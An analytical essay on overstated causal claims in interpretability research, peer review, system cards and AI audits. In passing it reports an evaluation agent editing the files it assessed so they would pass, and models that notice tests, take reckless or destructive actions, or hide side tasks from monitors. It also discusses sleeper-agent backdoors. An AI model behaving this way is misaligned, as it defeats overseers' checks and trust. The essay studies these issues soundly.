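The constants α and γ are the gains from writing for acceptance and from superficial reviewing when the other group is careful, while β and κ show how much each gain grows as the other group becomes less careful. Suppose α = −2, β = 5, γ = −3 and κ = 5. Authors then gain from writing for acceptance once more than 40% of reviews are superficial (y > 0.4), and reviewers gain from superficial reviewing once more than 60% of authors write for acceptance (x > 0.6). If the shares start at x = 0.3 and y = 0.2, both fall towards zero. With the same constants, both rise towards one if they start at x = 0.8 and y = 0.6.

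In this model, a brief campaign of careful audits has no lasting effect unless it moves both groups far enough towards the better state. Liu and colleagues present the model as a warning about a mechanism rather than a forecast, and their numerical examples are only illustrative. The workshop's experience fits the assumption that a surge in submissions strains reviewers, but it gives no estimate of β or κ, so we can't tell from it whether the field is near a tipping point.

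### Stating assumptions

Lin and Liu propose that venues add a disclosure rule to their submission requirements. Authors would have to:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper claims a cause or only an association.
2. Name the strategy that identifies the cause, if they claim one.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. Test each core assumption, show how the conclusions depend on it, or say what finding would count against it.
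5. Explain how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

They apply the rule to the indirect object paper by Wang and colleagues. The paper would have had to state three assumptions: that the circuit contains every pathway used for the task, that patching doesn't activate parallel circuits, and that the difference between the two names' logits captures the behaviour of interest. It would also have had to test the first two.

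Wang and colleagues had already tested the first and found large gaps, so the rule would have changed their presentation more than their experiments. They would have reported the failed test next to the claim that depends on it, and the fifth requirement would have pushed them towards a narrower conclusion. If a paper hasn't looked for parallel pathways, reviewers would know from the rule what to ask for.

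Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate. NeurIPS papers already include a checklist, and its guidelines say that answering "no" to some questions is typically not grounds for rejection. This protects honest authors, but it also means a "no" may have no consequences. James and colleagues point out that reviewers still have to check by hand whether the evidence supports the claims. Lan and colleagues want the field to develop shared guidelines, but they also warn that passing a checklist can create "a false sense of rigor".

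Lin and Liu argue that venues should teach reviewers to tell substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones. This may be difficult, since their own coders often disagreed about how fully an abstract disclosed a paper's assumptions. Requiring papers to report a test result would probably work better than requiring them to state an assumption. Researchers can copy "We assume no parallel pathway" from one paper to the next, but if they report what happens when the suspected backup heads are ablated together, reviewers have a number to compare with the claim. Bai and colleagues also criticize checklists because yes-or-no items force a verdict when the evidence is mixed. Reporting a test result avoids this problem too, because the result doesn't have to be a pass or a fail.

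Authors could avoid the rule by describing their results without causal language. If the new description is accurate, it also removes the overstatement.

### Running the code and reviewing after publication

Automated checks could make it practical to run the code for many more papers. The human evaluators in the study by Bai and colleagues averaged 2.2 hours per output, while MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for research by AI agents and about an hour for human-written repositories. But MechEvalAgent needs supervision, because in early runs it sometimes edited the files it was evaluating to make them pass, although its instructions forbade this. Stricter instructions and restrictions on file access mostly solved the problem.

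Existing conference rules limit how reviewers can use AI. ICML banned generative AI from reviewing in 2025, and in 2026 it allowed some reviewers to use language models, but only to understand papers and polish their reviews. The NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets banned AI agents from reviewing in 2026. The organisers could run an AI system themselves and pass the results to reviewers. For now, the track requires authors to submit code when their main contribution is a reusable tool. Authors may withhold code for analytical papers but must explain why, and reviewers then decide whether the paper contains enough detail to assess its claims.

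Running the code wouldn't catch every overstatement. A probe's results can reproduce perfectly even when the paper's claim that the model "uses" what the probe reads is wrong. In the example of the redundant refusal pathways, both researchers' code would run and return the same perfect scores, although each had found only half of the mechanism. Tests on new data or models could expose some of these errors, but when MechEvalAgent tested new models, it sometimes checked only a general claim about what the early layers do, which the human evaluators thought insufficient.

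Lan and colleagues propose continuing the review after publication. Researchers would use a shared platform to post replications, failed experiments and criticisms that are too small for a paper of their own. The platform would also record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on, and would warn everyone following a claim if someone refuted one of its assumptions. A reader who came across "the IOI circuit" could then find the later work on ablation methods and sentence templates without searching for it.

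This proposal fits how the field has corrected itself so far, since later papers revealed many of the problems with the indirect object circuit and with fact editing. Researchers already discuss such problems on forums and chat servers, where newcomers may never find the discussions. But the platform needs many active users, and Lan and colleagues hadn't yet recruited any. They hope that public records of reviews and small contributions will help researchers' careers. Until employers value those records, the platform will depend on volunteers from a community that already has too many papers to review.

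Arditi and colleagues want to reduce the load on reviewers by making authors more accountable. They suggest publishing authors' names on all submissions after review, including rejected ones, as ICLR already does. TMLR limits how many papers each person can submit. Someone who submits only single-author papers may submit two a year, while active reviewers and editors get twice the usual allowance. These measures could give reviewers more time to check the evidence behind the word "causal", though they wouldn't make reviewers question it.

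## Whether strong wording has misled conclusions about safety

Overstated wording does most harm when somebody acts on it. A developer deciding whether to release a model might read that researchers have found "the" circuit for deception and take the phrase at its strongest. To count as a case in which wording misled people about safety, an episode should meet four conditions:

- Someone drew a conclusion about whether an AI system is safe, or about how to make one safe.
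- The conclusion rested on the stronger reading of a term such as "faithful" or "causal".
- Later evidence undercut that stronger reading.
- A decision or a widely held belief depended on the conclusion.

Many corrected papers in the field would qualify if we dropped the last condition, and ordinary mistakes would too if we dropped the one about wording. None of the cases below clearly meets all four conditions, though some meet two or three.

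In their survey, Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that examines 1,000 autoencoder features seemingly related to malice, finds that none contributes to deception, and concludes that the model is safer. But features with harmless-looking descriptions were causing the deception. Although they class this kind of false confidence as a current risk, their examples of it are hypothetical. The one real episode they add concerns small networks that learn group operations, where nobody's safety was at stake.

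Joshi and colleagues write that mismatches between claims and evidence have "concrete consequences for reliability and safety". As evidence, they point out that interventions that work on benchmarks often fail on other inputs. These failures are evidence against the stronger claims, but they don't show that anyone relied on those claims.

The survey by Barez and colleagues contains an example that would be a case of strong wording misleading a conclusion about safety if it were not hypothetical. To show how editing could make a model safer, they imagine a web service whose model reveals an administrator's password whenever a prompt begins with a secret trigger. They propose to run causal tracing, treat the MLP with the largest effect as "the place that stores this faulty association", and edit that MLP with ROME. Hase and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that tracing effects barely help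 in choosing which layer to edit. The edit might work anyway, because edits succeed in nearly every layer. But an engineer who believed it had removed the association from its only location might not check whether other prompts still produce the password.

### Explanations and flawed image classifiers

Researchers can directly test how explanations affect people's decisions. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations reveal that a model relies on a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. In their motivating example, an engineer receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays by looking for a hospital's tag on the image.

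The researchers made such models on purpose by adding a tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as flawed if adding the cue to images it had assigned to other classes moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound if each of the three cues moved fewer than 10%.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw heat maps, scores from TCAV (a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses), or the training images that had most influenced a prediction. The researchers warned half of the groups about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

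| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning, because no group clearly rejected the flawed model. With a warning, only the TCAV group did. The conclusion about unwarned participants is slightly too strong, because the explanations did make them more doubtful of the flawed model, though not enough to reject it. Those who saw heat maps or TCAV scores rated it a point below the sound model, while those who saw only predictions rated both models 4.

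The study shows that an unremarkable heat map can't rule out a hidden cue, so a hospital that used one for that purpose would be making a mistake. It doesn't show that explanations create false trust, because the people most willing to recommend the flawed model were those who had no explanation.

Heat maps could also suggest that a model relied on the tag when it didn't. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where scores above 0.75 indicate high similarity. On pictures of dogs, guided backpropagation scored 0.88 when the model relied on the tag and 0.81 when it didn't. Plain gradients scored 0.71 and 0.76, so they matched the ideal map slightly better when the model ignored the tag. Guided backpropagation separated the two models better on X-rays of hands, where it scored 0.81 and 0.61.

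*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion with a different measure, which estimates how much information an explanation contains about whether the model relies on the cue, rather than asking people. Explanations often contained a good deal of this information, but in forms that people couldn't see. The two results are therefore compatible, and a person looking at a heat map is still likely to miss the model's reliance on the cue.

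Researchers can also test a suspected cue without a heat map. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, selects training texts that contain a cue but whose correct label isn't the one the cue usually goes with. Suppose most film reviews that mention an Oscar are positive. The method would check whether the model labels the negative reviews that mention one as positive more often than it does when the word is absent. If the difference is statistically significant, the method then tests the cue with altered texts.

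Ordinary accuracy tests are a poor way to detect a model's reliance on spurious correlations. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so a flawed model can keep scoring well until it is run on different data.

### System cards

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and the safety tests they ran. Since 2025, Anthropic's cards have included evidence from inside the model, much of it about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it has noticed the test, its results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

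Press coverage of Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) already used strong wording. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, wrote under a headline with the claim that the model "knows when it's being evaluated". The remark quoted in the title, which Claude wrote, is evidence that a model can produce the thought, but not that the thought changed the model's behavior.

Researchers have to intervene on a model to find out whether evaluation awareness changes its behaviour. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with" interpretability methods as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". In one experiment, it suppressed the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. A commentary on the card, thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic as reporting "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation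 with misuse, and limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic's causal verb, "led to", is appropriate because the experiment was an intervention.

Anthropic also gave two possible explanations of the result. The model might be more willing to assist misuse in practice than the tests suggest. Or noticing that a request looks like a test might be one of the ways the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same outside tests. thezvi thought it shouldn't be hard to find out which was right. The commentary adds that suppression reduced how often the model mentioned being in a test but had less effect on awareness it didn't mention, so it is unclear how much awareness the experiment removed. The true effect could be larger than the "modest" one.

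In April 2026, Anthropic reported that similar suppression increased deceptive behaviour more in Claude Opus 4.7 than it had in other recent models. The company still released the model. The internal evidence counted against the model, so reading too much into it would have led people to overestimate the risk rather than underestimate it.

Labels on features are easier to misread. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the methods in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists autoencoder features with names such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". It describes some features as "causally important" based on gradients. Gradients are a good way to choose which features to test, but showing that a feature is causally important requires an experiment that changes it. A feature's name describes the passages that activate it. An active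 "guilt" feature therefore isn't evidence that the model feels guilty, just as Templeton and colleagues warned that a deception feature doesn't show that a model deceives.

Anthropic makes a stronger claim in the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, writing that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". This could mean only that the activations during those actions contain information that the action breaks a rule, or, on a stronger reading, that the model recognises the rule and decides to break it. The difference matters to developers because a model that doesn't connect the rule with its own action may need clearer training on what the rule covers, while one that does needs a reason to obey it. Evidence that the information is present would support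 only the weaker reading. To support the stronger one, researchers could change the representation of that information and see whether the model still took the action, although even that wouldn't establish awareness in the everyday sense.

#### The Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, is worded more cautiously. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, not to findings about their internals. The analyses of internals appear in a chapter on how reliable the alignment assessment is, alongside tests for deliberate underperformance. Anthropic also reports that its monitoring "did not find" long-term strategic deception, which is a narrower claim than that there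 was none. It says the model is unusually good at controlling its written reasoning and completing secret side tasks undetected, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

The Mythos 5.2 card, from November 2026, includes a measure of evaluation awareness. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an automated investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from Anthropic's behavioural audit, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

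Anthropic defines the quantity as the model treating the situation as a test and letting "that awareness shape a substantive choice". "Shape" is a causal word, but a judge who reads that a representation was active before a choice has evidence only of association. The 43% is best understood as the share of transcripts in which the judge found such a connection convincing. cheema also complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

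That estimate matters more than the 43%, which is compatible with either a small problem or a serious one. Suppose auditors find misconduct in 1% of all transcripts and in none of those where the model noticed the test. If the model would otherwise have misbehaved equally often in both groups, its rate of misconduct without awareness would be about 1.8% (1% divided by 0.57). The rate could be far higher if the model mostly notices tests in the situations where it would otherwise be most likely to misbehave.

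*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum post, concludes that some verdicts in other parts of the card are "more confident than the methods warrant". It argues that monitoring the chain of thought misses reasoning the model doesn't write down, that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness, and that evaluators from the same model family may share the model's assumptions. It adds that none of this shows the model to be unsafe. The objection about chain-of-thought monitoring fits the hint-test results, in which models often left out what had influenced their answers.

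OpenAI corrected the wording of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it. The company added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and it renamed and revised a section on models that reason about how they will be graded. These changes concern behavioural tests, which shows that overly strong wording isn't confined to interpretability.

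The cards come closer to meeting the four conditions than any academic paper, because each one accompanies a release decision. But in the documented cases, the internal findings raised concerns, and the stated reason for changing a risk rating was the model's behaviour. There is no public record of a model being released because the developer overinterpreted an internal finding. Outsiders don't see most of the discussion before a release, so the lack of a record is only moderate evidence that this hasn't happened.

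### Research priorities

Strong wording could also have led researchers to work on the wrong things. In April 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known public case for interpretability as a safety tool. He compared the goal to a brain scan that would reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power, and said Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems this way by 2027. He cited the discovery of features and circuits as a reason for optimism, but acknowledged that researchers had found only a small fraction of the features in a large model.

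Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, replied the following month that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI. Its methods leave part of the computation unexplained, so failing to find deception doesn't show that there is none. Nanda didn't think behavioural tests would be reliable enough either, since a capable model could behave well during tests. He recommended combining several imperfect safeguards, including interpretability.

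Barez and colleagues point out that if an analysis covers 30% of a model's computation, a deception circuit could be in the other 70%. They want researchers to state what they searched, for instance by reporting that they found no deception circuit among the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores. The same problem affects autoencoders and other substitute networks that researchers study because they are easier to read, since the original model may compute deception in a way that its substitute doesn't.

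In December 2025, DeepMind's team announced that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to pragmatic interpretability, the task-based approach described earlier. One reason was the team's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders.

This episode is the best candidate for a case in which an overly strong belief had practical consequences. Researchers hoped that autoencoder features were the model's real units, and many of them worked on that basis for about two years before later tests weakened the hope. But evidence that overstated wording was responsible is lacking. Bricken and colleagues had taken no position on whether the features were real units, and a researcher who read their paper carefully could still have thought autoencoders worth trying. The superposition hypothesis gave a good reason to expect autoencoders to work, and that expectation had to be tested.

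The correction also came from ordinary testing, when DeepMind compared autoencoders with linear probes. It might have come sooner if early papers had included that comparison. Still, the people who ran the test and published the result had themselves invested work in the method, and the change took only a couple of years.

Nobody has measured what resources the detour used or what it delayed. Barez and colleagues note that training cross-layer transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders, can take thousands of hours of GPU time for a model with 9 billion parameters. They warn that heavy spending on interpretability could delay behavioural safeguards, but they class this as a long-term risk and give no example of a safeguard delayed this way. Not everyone agrees that the work was a detour, and Anthropic was still using autoencoder features to investigate its models in 2026. Amodei's target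 is for 2027, so it can't have been missed yet.

### The EU's documentation rules

Regulators could give interpretability claims legal weight. The EU AI Act, which Mahale quotes as amended in 2026, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to prepare technical documentation. Under Annex IV, this must include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of the technical measures needed to help people interpret the outputs. Article 86 gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

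Mahale calls mechanistic interpretability "the obvious source" of this evidence. The quoted passages don't support that, since none of them mentions circuits or any other internal mechanism. A bank could describe the general logic of a credit model by listing its inputs, what it was trained to predict, and how its score leads to a decision. The authorities might want more, but the bank would have to describe a circuit only if they interpreted "general logic" very demandingly.

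If a provider did rely on a circuit, Mahale proposes a test for whether its statement is fit to file:

1. List all the analysis settings that a competent analyst could defend.
2. Find a circuit under each combination of settings.
3. Turn each circuit into a standard statement with a fixed, published program.
4. File the statement only if the most common one makes up at least 1 − α of the total, where α is the disagreement the regulator will tolerate.

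With α at 0.2, at least 80% of the statements would have to agree. For GPT-2 small, 41% of the main kind of statement agreed. A much simpler statement, designed for people affected by a decision and with only two possible versions, reached 73%.

The test is useful because a regulator can apply it without deciding which settings are right. But it measures consistency rather than accuracy, so if every accepted method overlooked the same redundant pathway, the analysts could all agree on a statement that left it out. A circuit that passed would still need separate evidence before the provider could present it as the reason for the system's decisions.

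Mahale doesn't report that any company has filed circuit evidence. Outsiders couldn't easily find such a filing, because providers keep their technical documentation for the authorities and don't have to publish it. For now, the concern is about what regulators might accept in future. It would become an actual case if an authority approved a system based on a circuit and a later analysis showed that the system worked differently.

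### Audits and deployed probes

There is also evidence that tools for examining internals can lead people to correct conclusions. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting known biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found it. Their methods included autoencoder features, searches of the data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective.

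Because the researchers had planted the objective, they could check each team's conclusion against the truth. A team's features only had to point towards something it could confirm in other ways, even if they weren't the model's real units. The exercise doesn't show how much the features contributed, since the successful teams also had the training data. A planted fault may also be easier to find than one that develops during normal training.

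Barez and colleagues describe two other results, which give mixed evidence on whether examining a model's activations helps find faults that behavioural tests miss. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that activations could reveal when "sleeper agents", models with a planted backdoor, were about to misbehave, although these models pass standard behavioural tests. More recently, researchers gave automated auditing agents access to activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The agents did not clearly do better with the oracles than with behavioural tests alone.

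The probes that Kramár and colleagues developed to detect cyberattack requests to Gemini show how a safety decision can rest on the weaker interpretation of a result. Google could deploy the probes if they detected enough attacks with few enough false alarms, whether or not anyone believed that a probe had found how Gemini represents malicious intent.

Kramár and colleagues also found that combining the probes with a language model that classifies requests gave good accuracy with little computation, because a probe needs very little and can leave the harder cases to the slower classifier. Because they disclosed the probes' weakness against attackers who adapt, anyone responsible for the system knows to keep testing it against new attacks and to keep other safeguards in place.
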